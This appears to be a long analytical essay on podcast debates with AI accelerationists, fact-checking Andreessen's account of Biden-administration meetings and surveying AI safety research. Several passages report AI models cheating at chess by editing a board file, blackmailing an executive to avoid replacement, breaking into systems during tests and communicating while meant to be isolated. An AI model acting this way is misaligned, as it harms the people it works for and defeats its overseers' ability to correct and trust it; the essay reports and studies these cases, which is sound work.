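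Harris asked whether people could win against such a machine, and Andreessen's reply that they still enjoy the game doesn't answer him. Andreessen also said that a person with a computer is much better at chess than a person alone. This is true, but only because the computer chooses the moves. A player who overrules a modern chess engine usually makes the position worse. If AI becomes as good at running companies as it is at chess, managers may also learn to stop overruling it, and so give up control without anyone having decided to.

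Harbinger next asked whether retraining would be painful for workers who lose their jobs. He had raised a serious objection, but Andreessen answered with a point about employment, and Harbinger stayed on that subject. The exchange therefore counts as a single challenge. Harbinger's question about retraining was fair, and he wasn't flattering his guest, but he didn't know the argument well enough to see that Andreessen had stopped addressing it.

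### What Harris's follow-up questions drew out

Harris is a neuroscientist and philosopher who had been warning about AI since at least 2016, when he gave a TED talk about losing control of it. Harris (2023) presented his conversation with Andreessen, *Debating the Future of AI*, as a debate. His episode page also lists the boards on which Andreessen sits, including Meta's, so readers could see what his guest stood to gain or lose.

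Andreessen and Harris agreed on more than the title suggests. According to Summify's *Debating the Future of AI*, an automatic summary of the two-hour episode, both thought that intelligence was the main source of human progress and that a worldwide pause was unrealistic because AI is too profitable to give up. Harris was therefore objecting to the idea that the danger is a superstition, not defending safety advocates' most drastic proposals.

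Andreessen told Harris, as he had written in the essay, that the fear of AI deciding to kill people is a category error, because AI has no evolved drives. Harris replied that AI could kill people without malice, just as people building a house kill the insects in the ground without having anything against them. He argued that a general intelligence would have some autonomy and might form aims that nobody foresaw.

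Harris's insect example is a good answer to the argument from evolution, which doesn't rule out an AI that harms people while doing something else. His step from general intelligence to autonomy is weaker. General intelligence doesn't strictly imply autonomy, because a system can know about everything and still only answer questions. He would have been safer arguing that companies would add autonomy on purpose, because customers pay more for a system that does the work than for one that describes it.

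Under this pressure, Andreessen turned to what he called a thermodynamic objection. A computer needs electricity, so people could unplug a hostile AI or disable it with an electromagnetic pulse. Harris said that hospitals, banks and much else would come to depend on AI, so pulling the plug might bring them down too. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. The world recovered within days or weeks, so Harris was wrong if he meant that switching off such systems would be impossible. But it would be expensive, and officials who weren't yet sure that an AI was dangerous would have a strong reason to wait.

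Andreessen also pointed out that large language models can discuss moral questions with sophistication. He saw them as a mirror of everything people have written, including its virtues and flaws. This counts against the old fear that an AI would follow an order too literally, with disastrous results, because it didn't understand what people want. Modern models usually understand that very well, but a model can understand a moral argument without acting on it. Harris mentioned a chatbot that had urged its user to leave his wife. That was Microsoft's Bing, in a February 2023 conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, and it could surely have answered questions about the ethics of marriage correctly.

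These answers are hard to reconcile with the essay. If AI can no more have goals than a toaster can, nobody needs to plan how to unplug a hostile AI or teach AI morals. Andreessen could be offering them as fallbacks in case he is wrong. That would be sensible, but it would then matter how good the fallbacks are, which is what safety researchers study. Harris got these answers by asking a second and third question on the same subject. As far as the summary shows, Andreessen was being pressed on a claim in all three exchanges. Harbinger had used Harris's own example and got a story about a railway worker.

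### Patel's reply

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had interviewed Andreessen early in 2023. On June 13, a week after the essay appeared, Patel published "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI". He agreed with much of the essay, including that harm could follow if China developed advanced AI first. But he complained that Andreessen had called safety advocates cultists and questioned their motives without addressing their main worry, that people may fail to control the AI they build.

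Patel's first point is that building a thing doesn't guarantee control of it, and that "a hacker like Marc should know that". He notes that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down, and that biologists in Wuhan did not want to release a pandemic. The Wuhan example is a poor one because nobody has established that the biologists released it. One reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that the operators were to blame for Chernobyl. They did make serious mistakes, but the reactor also had a design flaw, and the power surged when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, which makes Chernobyl a strong example of the danger of relying on an off switch.

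He then addressed the phrase "math and code". He wrote that a tiger is only a collection of biochemical reactions but can still hurt you, so we can't tell what something can do just from knowing what it's made of.

Patel also wrote that AI is "potentially more powerful than any human". Another reader objected that Andreessen had promised only to "augment human intelligence". But Andreessen writes that AI may be the most important thing our civilization has ever created, and he hopes it will help to cure all diseases. A system that could do that would know things no person knows. He may be right that it would stay under control, but he needs an argument for that, and the argument becomes harder to make as the benefits he promises grow.

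A third reader compared regulating AI to regulating lasers in case somebody builds one that cuts through the Earth's core. The reader wrote that nuclear bombs and viruses demonstrably exist, whereas superhuman AI was science fiction, and that laws should rest on evidence. This is a better version of Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis than the one in the essay. It also depends heavily on the date, because AI was already improving quickly in 2023, while lasers weren't getting closer each year to cutting through the Earth's core.

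Patel argued that much of the harm from China building advanced AI first would come from a lack of attention to alignment. If that is right, speed alone isn't enough, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. Another reader thought the opposite was true, since the Chinese government has strong reasons to make AI follow its political line. That is a fair objection to the idea that China would ignore alignment. But keeping a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen Square is much easier than keeping a very capable system from deceiving its operators, and success at the first doesn't guarantee success at the second.

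The most original comment accepted Andreessen's premise that people will stay in charge. Each nuclear power controls its own bombs, the reader wrote, but none controls the situation the bombs create. If missiles had been easier to hide and submarines easier to find, the safest strategy might have been to strike first, and nobody could have known in advance that it wouldn't be. AI that obeys its owners perfectly could still put them in a similar position.

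Because Patel was writing, he could quote a sentence, answer it and stay on it without a guest who might change the subject to John Henry, but Andreessen didn't have to respond. When Andreessen debated Harris two weeks later, he still called the fear a category error, and his closest answer to Patel's point about control was the power plug.

### Does AI have goals?

In 2023 a host who doubted that AI had no goals had to rely mostly on thought experiments. Researchers have since run real ones.

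Early in 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, told several AI models to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. When they were losing, some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to cheat without being told to, for instance by editing the file that recorded the pieces' positions.

That June, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. In one test, a model managed a fictional firm's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI did so in most of their runs. Like the models that used blackmail, the bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) drifted towards misrepresenting their abilities because it worked.

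Anthropic designed its scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail, and said it had not seen models do this in real use. The models may also have been acting out a familiar story. None of this shows that they want anything the way a person does, but a blackmail email would do the same damage even if the model sending it were only acting out a story.

In the sense that matters for safety, Andreessen was wrong that AI has no goals. He was right that it hasn't inherited a struggle for survival, and most of what today's systems pursue comes from people's instructions. But he also told Harris that language models are a mirror of humanity. People have written a great deal about creatures that will do anything to stay alive, and a model can learn that behavior from text without having evolved it.

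## Andreessen's account of meetings with the Biden administration

In 2023 Andreessen predicted that AI regulation would end up protecting a few large companies from competition. In late 2024 he said that Biden administration officials had told him in person that this was their plan. Unlike the text of an executive order, what an official said in a private meeting can't be looked up, so a host can't easily test the claim.

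### The first versions

Andreessen had earlier described private conversations in Washington in milder terms. Fortune (2023) reported that he described two kinds. In one, people were angry with the tech companies and wanted to damage them. In the other, everyone wanted American AI to succeed once somebody had brought up China.

Andreessen says the meetings that alarmed him took place in May 2024. That July, he and his a16z co-founder, Ben Horowitz, explained on their own podcast why they were supporting Donald Trump and discussed their dealings with the White House. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the episode at length. Horowitz said they had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. In the passages Techdirt quotes, he doesn't say which official said what.

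Horowitz mocked the White House for thinking it knew a lot about AI, including "that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies would be able to build big models. These are forecasts, and officials can expect start-ups to fail without intending to ban them.

But in the July episode, Andreessen and Horowitz also described something closer to a threat, saying officials had told them that the government could make areas of mathematics secret. One listener, commenting that November on Legal Insurrection's *Tech Billionaire Tells Joe Rogan the Govt. Plan ‘to Control AI’* (2024), said the only clear point in the episode had been that the administration wanted to "ban basic math" and kill cryptocurrency.

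### Rogan, Weiss and Fridman

The story reached a mass audience on November 26, 2024, three weeks after Trump won the election, when Andreessen appeared on The Joe Rogan Experience, one of the most popular podcasts in the world. He described "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in". As Legal Insurrection quotes him, officials said that AI would be "two or three companies and we're just gonna control them". He said they also told him that nobody should bother to found a start-up, because they would not permit one to succeed. Andreessen's account presented as an order what Horowitz had described in July as a forecast.

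Rogan said little in the exchange. According to Inside Analysis, he asked "Can you talk about it?", said "Wow" twice, then asked, "When you leave a meeting like that, what do you do?" Andreessen replied that you go and endorse Donald Trump. Asking for a name would have been more useful than Rogan's last question, which set up a punchline.

A sympathetic writer for the conservative blog Power Line (2024) watched the episode and thought Andreessen "obviously a smart guy", but still found it "not at all clear" who from the administration had laid out such a plan.

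Even without knowing anything about AI policy, Rogan could have asked who was speaking, how many people were in the room, and whether Andreessen was quoting the official or summarising him. His staff could have asked the White House for a reply, since Biden's officials were in office for another eight weeks. The Biden White House also published visitor logs, which a researcher could have searched for names and dates, though not for what anyone said.

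In December Andreessen repeated the claim on *Honestly*, the podcast of Bari Weiss, the journalist who founded The Free Press. The episode's page, titled *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in The Free Press. It also presents his story as fact, describing a discussion of "how President Biden tried to kill tech and control AI".

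This time, Andreessen described an instruction to investors. He told Weiss that officials had said "flat out", "don't fund AI startups". He said they would wrap the two or three chosen companies in a "government cocoon", but added that he was paraphrasing. He again said he had objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public and taught everywhere. According to him, the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to this mathematics if it decided it needed to.

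On December 14, TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that nobody knew whom Andreessen had met or how the other people present would recall the discussions. If Weiss asked him for names, his answer had not become public. Three names had come up on the July podcast, but TechCrunch didn't connect them with the meetings, and neither Andreessen nor Horowitz had said that those three people made the threats.

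Fridman's second interview with Andreessen, released in January 2025, includes a much vaguer version of the account. At 3:25:08 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen described government pressure on social media, banks and cryptocurrency companies, and then a "declared intent" to put AI under "the same kind of censorship and control regime". He did not mention a meeting or a limit on the number of companies in that passage. When he finished, Fridman asked about his posts on X.

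Two hours earlier, Fridman had asked him to explain his claim that officials had illegally pressured social media companies to censor people (1:31:32). Andreessen cited sources that listeners could check: internal Twitter documents that Elon Musk had released, about 2,000 pages of material from a congressional investigation, and Mark Zuckerberg's own account. He also called for investigations and prosecutions, and said, "You need to know what happened." He did not name the officials in the AI meetings, which would have helped people learn what happened there.

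### What Buchanan and Altman said

New York Times columnist Ezra Klein was the first of these hosts to ask a former Biden official about the story. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (March 4, 2025), he interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been the White House's special adviser on AI, and played him a clip of Andreessen. The clip probably came from *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, an interview with Times columnist Ross Douthat that first aired on January 17, 2025.

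In the clip, Andreessen said that he and Horowitz had met "very senior people in the White House", who told him that there would be no start-ups and that the days when anyone could write code and release it on the internet were over. He also said that this was the agenda for Biden's second term, which never happened.

Klein asked Buchanan whether he had been part of that conversation, and Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once. When Klein asked whether the clip described their meeting, Buchanan said Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competition. Buchanan defended the administration's record on competition, saying that the 2023 executive order had a long section on it, a memo on government purchasing directed agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors, and the CHIPS and Science Act had provisions to promote it.

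Buchanan didn't deny that he or a colleague had made such remarks, and Klein didn't ask him whether they had. Klein's clip ended before any mention of mathematics, so Buchanan had no reason to discuss that either. Klein suggested that Andreessen was reacting to an argument Klein had heard from safety advocates, though not necessarily from the administration. These advocates argue that a government can't regulate the most powerful models if anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run it at home.

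Buchanan was more direct about regulatory capture. He said that the closest the administration came to imposing regulation was the order's requirement to share safety test results, and that the few companies it covered hadn't known it was coming and weren't all pleased. This is a good answer to the charge that those companies had written the rules, but it doesn't address Andreessen's charge that the government meant to take control of them.

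Later in December 2024, Weiss asked Sam Altman of OpenAI, who would have gained from the alleged plan, about Andreessen's claim. Altman said, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Weiss then asked whether AI companies had been meeting the administration to discuss such an arrangement. Altman said OpenAI had been in a room with officials and other companies but had never heard anything like it. He doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan.

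Altman would have had good reason to deny a secret deal in OpenAI's favour, and nothing suggests that he attended Andreessen's meetings. But he also called Biden's officials "not that effective", so he wasn't protecting them. By asking Altman about the story, Weiss did more to test it than Rogan or Fridman did. Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo don't appear to have given public accounts of their meetings with Andreessen.

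### The published policy

The administration's public position on open models was nearly the opposite of what Andreessen reported. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, Raimondo's department advised against restricting them for now. Buchanan told Klein that the government had asked for public comments and had not yet found evidence that would justify limits.

The administration did work closely with the leading companies. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, it offered to help them protect their technology from spies, and the new AI Safety Institute arranged to test their models. But the testing was voluntary, and Buchanan said one of the institute's agreements was with xAI, Elon Musk's start-up. a16z had joined a $6 billion funding round for xAI in May 2024, the same month that, by Andreessen's account, officials told him not to fund AI start-ups.

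None of this rules out a plan for 2025, because "for the time being" allows for a later change and officials sometimes say things in private that they wouldn't put in a report. But the published policy shows that an official who described open-source AI as finished in May was contradicting the advice the government gave in July.

The remark about physics is partly accurate historically. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to design nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen produced it. But physicists kept publishing most nuclear physics, and Congress had to pass a law to keep the rest secret. No such law covers AI. Under the ordinary rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Researchers had also published the main ideas behind language models years earlier. So anyone who made this threat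 was claiming a power the administration didn't have.

### How much of the story stands up

| Part of the story | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen discussed AI with the Biden White House | Confirmed | Buchanan recalls one meeting, about start-ups and competition |
| The meetings that alarmed him were in May 2024 | Uncontested | His own account; Buchanan gave no date |
| The administration planned to limit AI to two or three companies | Disputed | Buchanan cites the record on competition; Altman doesn't think it's true |
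| It had decided to end open-source AI | Disputed | The July 2024 report advised against restrictions for the time being |
| An official told him not to fund start-ups | Unverifiable | Horowitz supports him but shares his interests; nobody has published notes or a recording |
| An official threatened to classify mathematics | Unverifiable | The two men have said so since July 2024; Klein didn't ask Buchanan |

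Andreessen's claim about start-ups most likely came from hearing a forecast as a plan. Buchanan told Klein that the cost of building ever larger models tends to "force things towards big companies", though he said the administration was pushing against this. Andreessen similarly told Fridman that only giant cloud-computing companies and foreign governments' wealth funds could supply the billions needed to build the largest models (3:18:35). An official who said in May 2024 that start-ups had no chance of building such models would have been exaggerating a view that Andreessen partly shares.

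The remark about mathematics is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because it is an odd thing to mishear and both men reported it within about two months of the meetings. Somebody may well have said it, perhaps as a boast or in answer to a hypothetical question. But one official's remark, which even Andreessen reports with an "if", is weak evidence of a national policy.

### How others used the story

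Some outlets added to Andreessen's account when they repeated it. Legal Insurrection wrote that he "walked out" of the White House meetings and endorsed Trump. In the exchange it quotes, Rogan asks only what you do when you leave such a meeting, and Andreessen's endorsement came about two months after the meetings. The day after the episode, Hot Air (2024) said that the government was picking the winners of the AI race. Its writer had long predicted a Chinese-style social credit system in America and said that Andreessen "confirms" it.

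The clip from Honestly resurfaced in March 2026, just after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The company had sought guarantees that the military wouldn't use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, as Fortune (2026) reported. That weekend David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to the clip and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work at Anthropic. Some had, including Tarun Chhabra, formerly of the National Security Council. But where they worked in 2026 isn't evidence of what anyone told Andreessen in 2024, and Sacks wasn't a witness. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group's site that reported his post, also quoted one of the group's vice presidents, who linked the clip to government grants for algorithms that he said would eliminate right-leaning media. Andreessen didn't mention such grants in his account of the meetings.

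By the summer of 2026 critics were using the story against Andreessen. Techdirt reported that the Trump administration had made Anthropic switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. It quoted Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI policy, as saying that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman didn't specify what OpenAI had changed during its talks with the government before a release. In September Altman called the administration's review of another model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

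Techdirt argues that Trump was doing what Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of planning, and that their silence about it proves they only ever wanted access to power. It quotes the investor Jason Calacanis, who said Silicon Valley was angry "Because Biden didn't return their calls." But Calacanis was describing other people's motives and said he wasn't giving his own belief. Biden never met the two men, but they had more access than most investors get, having met his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary.

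Horowitz could also defend himself by citing what he said in July 2024, that governments should regulate AI once "things start happening that do need regulation", and arguing that the models of 2026 are dangerous enough to justify Trump's restrictions. But the same principle would excuse much of what alarmed Andreessen, who told Weiss that officials would classify the mathematics only if they decided they needed to.

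## Verdon with sympathetic hosts, 2023 to 2026

In June 2026, while the Trump administration and Anthropic were in dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Verdon gave an interview in Berkeley to Steve Hsu, John Greer and Lei Huang. The three were making a documentary, *Machine God*, and Hsu also released the conversation on his podcast, Manifold. They recorded it at Manifest, a forecasting festival that opened on June 12 at Lighthaven, a venue popular with safety advocates.

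Hsu began by joking that they had barricaded the door because an "army of doomers" had heard Verdon was there. Verdon joked that when worried people approach him at parties, he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder, and Hsu replied, "Most of them do."

Hsu later told Verdon, "I think I'm with you," but he was agreeing only that if half the world slows down AI and the other half doesn't, the second half will dominate. Many safety advocates believe this too, which is why they want a worldwide pause rather than a national one.

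The film also makes it hard to call Hsu an ally of e/acc. On their fundraising page, Manifund's *machine god documentary film*, the team say they want to help "elites and people in power to understand existential risk" and would be disappointed if the film didn't lead more people to work on AI safety. Most of the 15 interviewees they list are safety advocates, including Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, and Verdon isn't among them. The team wrote the page for donors, so it may make the film sound more alarmed than it is. But Hsu also told Verdon that the film had become "very doomer-ish" because he had let his colleagues' pessimism overwhelm him. Hsu had also interviewed Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, for Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, so he knew the arguments against Verdon well.

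### The safety case in Hsu's words

Hsu asked what Verdon says to people who are "wedded to this ape body" and think nothing could make up for humanity's disappearance. Verdon replied that genes and ideas compete to survive, that it helps to step back and look at the whole competition, and that lifelike matter of any kind is rare and precious. He went on to talk about the growth of complexity, then stopped and asked what the question had been.

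A few minutes later Hsu tried again, saying that safety advocates might accept genetic engineering, uploaded minds and alien intelligences, but would veto any future in which the "little ape-like thing goes away". Verdon answered that people must "accelerate or die". He said that evolution would keep changing humans even without machines, and that people who embrace technology are more likely to pass on their genes and ideas, while "doomers" select themselves out of the gene pool.

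The claim was therefore challenged, but neither answer meets the objection. A woman whose distant descendants will be very different from her has not suffered the same loss as one whose children are all killed.

Hsu accidentally supplied a counterexample to the evolutionary argument when he joked that people who reject progress can "always join the Amish". The Amish population of North America has doubled about every 20 years, far faster than the surrounding population. Avoiding technology has worked very well for the Amish as a way of passing on their genes and ideas. Their success doesn't show that the whole world could live as they do, because they rely on their neighbours' hospitals and army.

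Hsu also stated the safety case in words that its supporters wouldn't use, since few people who fear extinction think of their children as ape-like things. His own view was that if some ape with a working memory of ten objects is still in charge in the far future, "something went very, very badly wrong".

One host gave Verdon an extra argument. He said that an AI running on a quantum computer would be aware of many coherent outcomes at once, so a whole multiverse is at stake, and that safety advocates who worry about a small risk of extinction miss this upside. The argument assumes that all the outcomes in quantum mechanics really happen, which physicists dispute. Even if they all happen, each one counts in proportion to its probability. A 10% chance of extinction would then mean extinction in a tenth of the multiverse, so the gamble would be no better than before.

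### Variety and ruin

On Manifold, Verdon mainly complained that safety advocates want to "kill variance", meaning the spread of possible outcomes. He compared them to someone who sees a water bottle at the edge of a table and can't bear not knowing whether it will fall. He thought they would give up an enormous possible reward for a future they can control.

In his best objection, Hsu said they would probably reply, "We'll take as much variance as we can get", as long as the risk of something terrible happening to humans is as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions are extreme and unpredictable events. He said a society that suppresses them becomes stiff and cracks when the world changes. Hsu agreed with the parts about adapting and did not repeat the objection.

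People often limit the worst outcomes while leaving room for very good ones. A drug trial can stop a poisonous drug after it has harmed a few volunteers, while a very good drug goes on to reach millions of people. Verdon praised San Francisco's start-ups for their variety, but investors can fund such risky companies partly because limited liability means they can lose only what they put in, and this cap on losses leads to more experiments.

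Verdon's argument would be stronger if nobody could tell dangerous experiments from valuable ones beforehand. That may be true of very powerful AI, since the same system might cure diseases or escape control. Caution would then mean giving up some valuable experiments. But the disagreement would be about how well people can recognise danger, which Verdon did not discuss.

He also compared AI to the stock market, where cautious people keep their money safe but only those who take calculated risks see it compound. Suppose a bet triples your money nine times out of ten and otherwise wipes you out. If you stake everything every time, each round multiplies your money by 2.7 on average, but the chance that you have anything left is about 12% after 20 rounds (0.9²⁰) and about 0.5% after 50.

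Verdon told Hsu that he wants to maximize the "coherence time of civilization", or how long it lasts. Someone with that aim should be especially worried about ruin. He also cited Fisher's work on variation again, but natural selection needs survivors. Other beetles can replace a variety that dies out, but humanity doesn't yet have a replacement.

### Does controlling AI require a world government?

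Hsu asked what the future would look like if safety advocates got their way, and Verdon described a world government with a single AI that manipulates everyone. Hsu then turned this into what he called a syllogism. If Singapore stayed out of an agreement and kept building AI, he argued, it would "win the game", so controlling AI requires a world government. That government would control the laboratories, and the people running it could control everyone else.

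Verdon added that it would have to watch "every ounce of compute" and "every person in a basement", and ban whole branches of knowledge. Hsu brought up the novel *Dune*, in which humanity has outlawed thinking machines after a war and executes anyone who builds one. When he asked whether safety advocates want that world, Verdon said, "I mean, practically, yeah."

Nobody disputed any of this. Hsu had spoken for the absent side several times, but here he built the argument himself.

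The argument's first step is weak, because countries already limit some dangerous technologies without a world government. Nearly all have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, which lets international inspectors into chemical plants. Singapore also couldn't train a leading model without advanced chips, and Verdon had told Fridman that the supply of those chips depends on only a few companies. An agreement among the governments that host those companies could provide much of the control needed.

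Hsu's argument becomes stronger over time because cheaper chips and better training methods reduce the hardware needed for a given level of ability. Inspectors can now concentrate on a limited number of huge data centres, but they might one day have to check offices, and eventually basements. That is a serious problem for a permanent ban on powerful AI, but much less of one for a pause of a few years.

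Hsu also said he couldn't remember meeting a "doomer" who was a strong free-market libertarian, and Verdon called this an "interesting correlation". Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hsu's team interviewed for the film, comes close to being one. He wants strict rules for the most powerful AI but supports free markets on most other subjects, and he founded an organization that campaigns against restrictions on American shipping.

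### The government that Verdon supports

Verdon thought a government had just taken control of AI. He said Anthropic had "lost control of their own model" and that its other customers could no longer use it. He was presumably referring to the order to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Verdon, who had called for "separation of AI and state" in 2023, did not object when the administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw its product. He blamed Anthropic for training its models to be good at cyberattacks, and said the company "kind of did this to themselves". He said he was "aligned with the current admin" and described its AI policy as good, with a libertarian and deregulatory tendency. Neither Hsu nor Greer asked him how the order fit that description.

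Verdon reasonably concluded from the episode that if one company is far ahead, a government that wants control has only one company to deal with. But he also said there would have been no dispute if OpenAI and xAI had models as capable as Mythos. The administration restricted an OpenAI model too that summer, so having more leading companies seems to have given officials more companies to supervise.

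### Greer's questions

John Greer took over from Hsu for the last part of the interview. He asked Verdon whether, if campaigners won a pause on the most advanced AI in the United States, Verdon would want China to keep going or to pause as well.

The question was clever because either answer would have weakened his position. He had said earlier that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI power between countries or companies, and a pause by one side would create such a gap. If he wanted China to carry on, he would be choosing the outcome he fears most, but if he wanted it to stop, he would be admitting that a worldwide pause is sometimes better than a pause by one side.

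Verdon said that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because the benefits of AI are too great. Greer did not ask again which outcome Verdon would prefer, so this counts as a single challenge.

Verdon's suspicion has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in the world. But germs need little space. Cheating on AI would be harder to hide as long as training a leading model still takes buildings full of chips that use as much electricity as a city.

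Greer also told Verdon that people at the event treated him like an "info hazard", a piece of information too dangerous to spread. One man, whom Greer wouldn't name on camera, was shocked to hear about the interview and asked, "You're gonna give this guy a platform?" Greer replied that the man should want people to hear the best arguments and decide for themselves.

That is a good answer if people also hear the best arguments on the other side. They probably will in the film, where most of the known interviewees are safety advocates. The team's later podcast episode, Manifold's *Machine God*, also has chapters on the plea for a pause and on reasons to slow down AI. But listeners to Verdon's episode get only Hsu's brief summaries. Verdon said he was happy to debate anyone one-on-one, and he has debated critics elsewhere, including Vitalik Buterin. The venue was full of safety advocates, and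 his hosts could have invited one to join the conversation.

### "Literally stateless machines"

Verdon told Hsu that safety advocates imagine AIs as greedy humans who have evolved to be wary of others and attack first. He said today's models have "little to no interest in self-persistence" and are "literally stateless machines". They start up with a bunch of notes, do some work and shut down, he said, like the hero of the film *Memento*. Hsu did not dispute this and asked about the distant future.

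A stateless program keeps nothing from one request to the next, and a language model on its own can fairly be described as stateless. Its weights don't normally change while it works, so it has information about an earlier session only if a person or other software gives it a record. AI agents use these records as memory to continue long tasks.

*Memento* is an unfortunate example. Its hero can't form new memories, but he still hunts the man he believes killed his wife, using notes and tattoos as a guide. He kills the wrong man because the notes are misleading, and he wrote some of them to deceive himself. A few minutes earlier, Verdon had also said that machine consciousness was becoming a serious question "especially as the AIs have persistence".

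His claim about what models want is separate, because a model can resist being shut down without remembering earlier sessions. In the blackmail tests that Anthropic published in 2025, the model read the emails and made its threat within a single session. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes some of a model's reasoning from that test. The model had orders to serve American interests, and it treated survival as a means to that goal. It reasoned that it could no longer serve those interests if it was decommissioned, and decided to use the executive's affair against him.

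*Teaching Claude Why* came out on May 8, about five weeks before the interview, and Verdon could have cited part of it to support his claim about "current" models. Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, scored 0% on these tests, so the claim was more accurate in 2026 than it would have been a year earlier. But the improvement came from safety training at Anthropic, the company he accused of obsessing over dangerous AI. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

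Two reports published after the June recording bear on this, though Verdon couldn't have known about them. In August 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had taken part in a break-in at another company during a test, and that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages. In September Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into real computer systems during security tests.

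METR thought the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored, and Anthropic blamed reckless pursuit of the assigned task. Neither report describes agents acting to preserve themselves, which fits Verdon's claim that models have little interest in surviving. But the reports make that claim much less reassuring, because agents without much memory or any wish to survive still attacked real targets.

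Verdon added that if AIs ever come to value their survival, people who talk of unplugging them and bombing data centres will provoke a war. The blackmail test partly supports this, because the model made its threat after learning that the firm planned to replace it. But the plan was an ordinary business decision, and if people have to avoid such decisions for fear of how an AI will react, they have already lost the control that safety advocates want to keep.

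### Does fear of AI make AI more dangerous?

Verdon said he tells worried people that if they stop thinking about AI doom, it becomes much less likely. This is his idea of hyperstition, and neither Hsu nor Greer questioned it.

Most of Verdon's examples depend on what people do. In one, researchers obsessed with terrible viruses may create one and let it escape. Greer gave a better example when he mentioned that Sam Altman had given Yudkowsky some credit for progress in AI. Verdon agreed, and said that safety advocates had described human-level AI so vividly that entrepreneurs recognised a valuable product and hired the believers to build it.

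Fear can also prevent what people are afraid of, depending on what they do about it. Programmers worried for years that computers would misread the year 2000, and they fixed most of the important software in time.

Verdon didn't mention the most direct route, in which an AI learns to misbehave from text about AIs that misbehave. Only a month earlier, Euronews (2026) had reported that Anthropic blamed its models' blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

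In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models from scratch, which let them control the text about AI in each model's training data. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed nearly all discussion of AI, along with sinister fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which described AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

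They then gave each model thousands of choices between two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
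| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Verdon was therefore partly right. The model trained on almost no text about AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on what people normally write. But adding examples of bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none in unfamiliar scenarios. After all the models had further training to turn them into assistants, the one with the extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. The harm lasted, however, in some models that were trained on the bad examples only near the end of their initial training.

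The results don't support his advice to stop thinking about doom. Saying nothing about doom helped much less than giving good examples. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, and writing them requires imagining the harm in detail. For part of the work, Tice and colleagues used stories from Hyperstition, a group that had curated hundreds of thousands of them.

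Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in much more capable models. They think Claude probably learned its expectations about AI from science fiction and fell back on them where its safety training had gaps. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, training a model on examples of an AI resisting temptation cut its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons. The model seems to have benefited from more thought about the danger.

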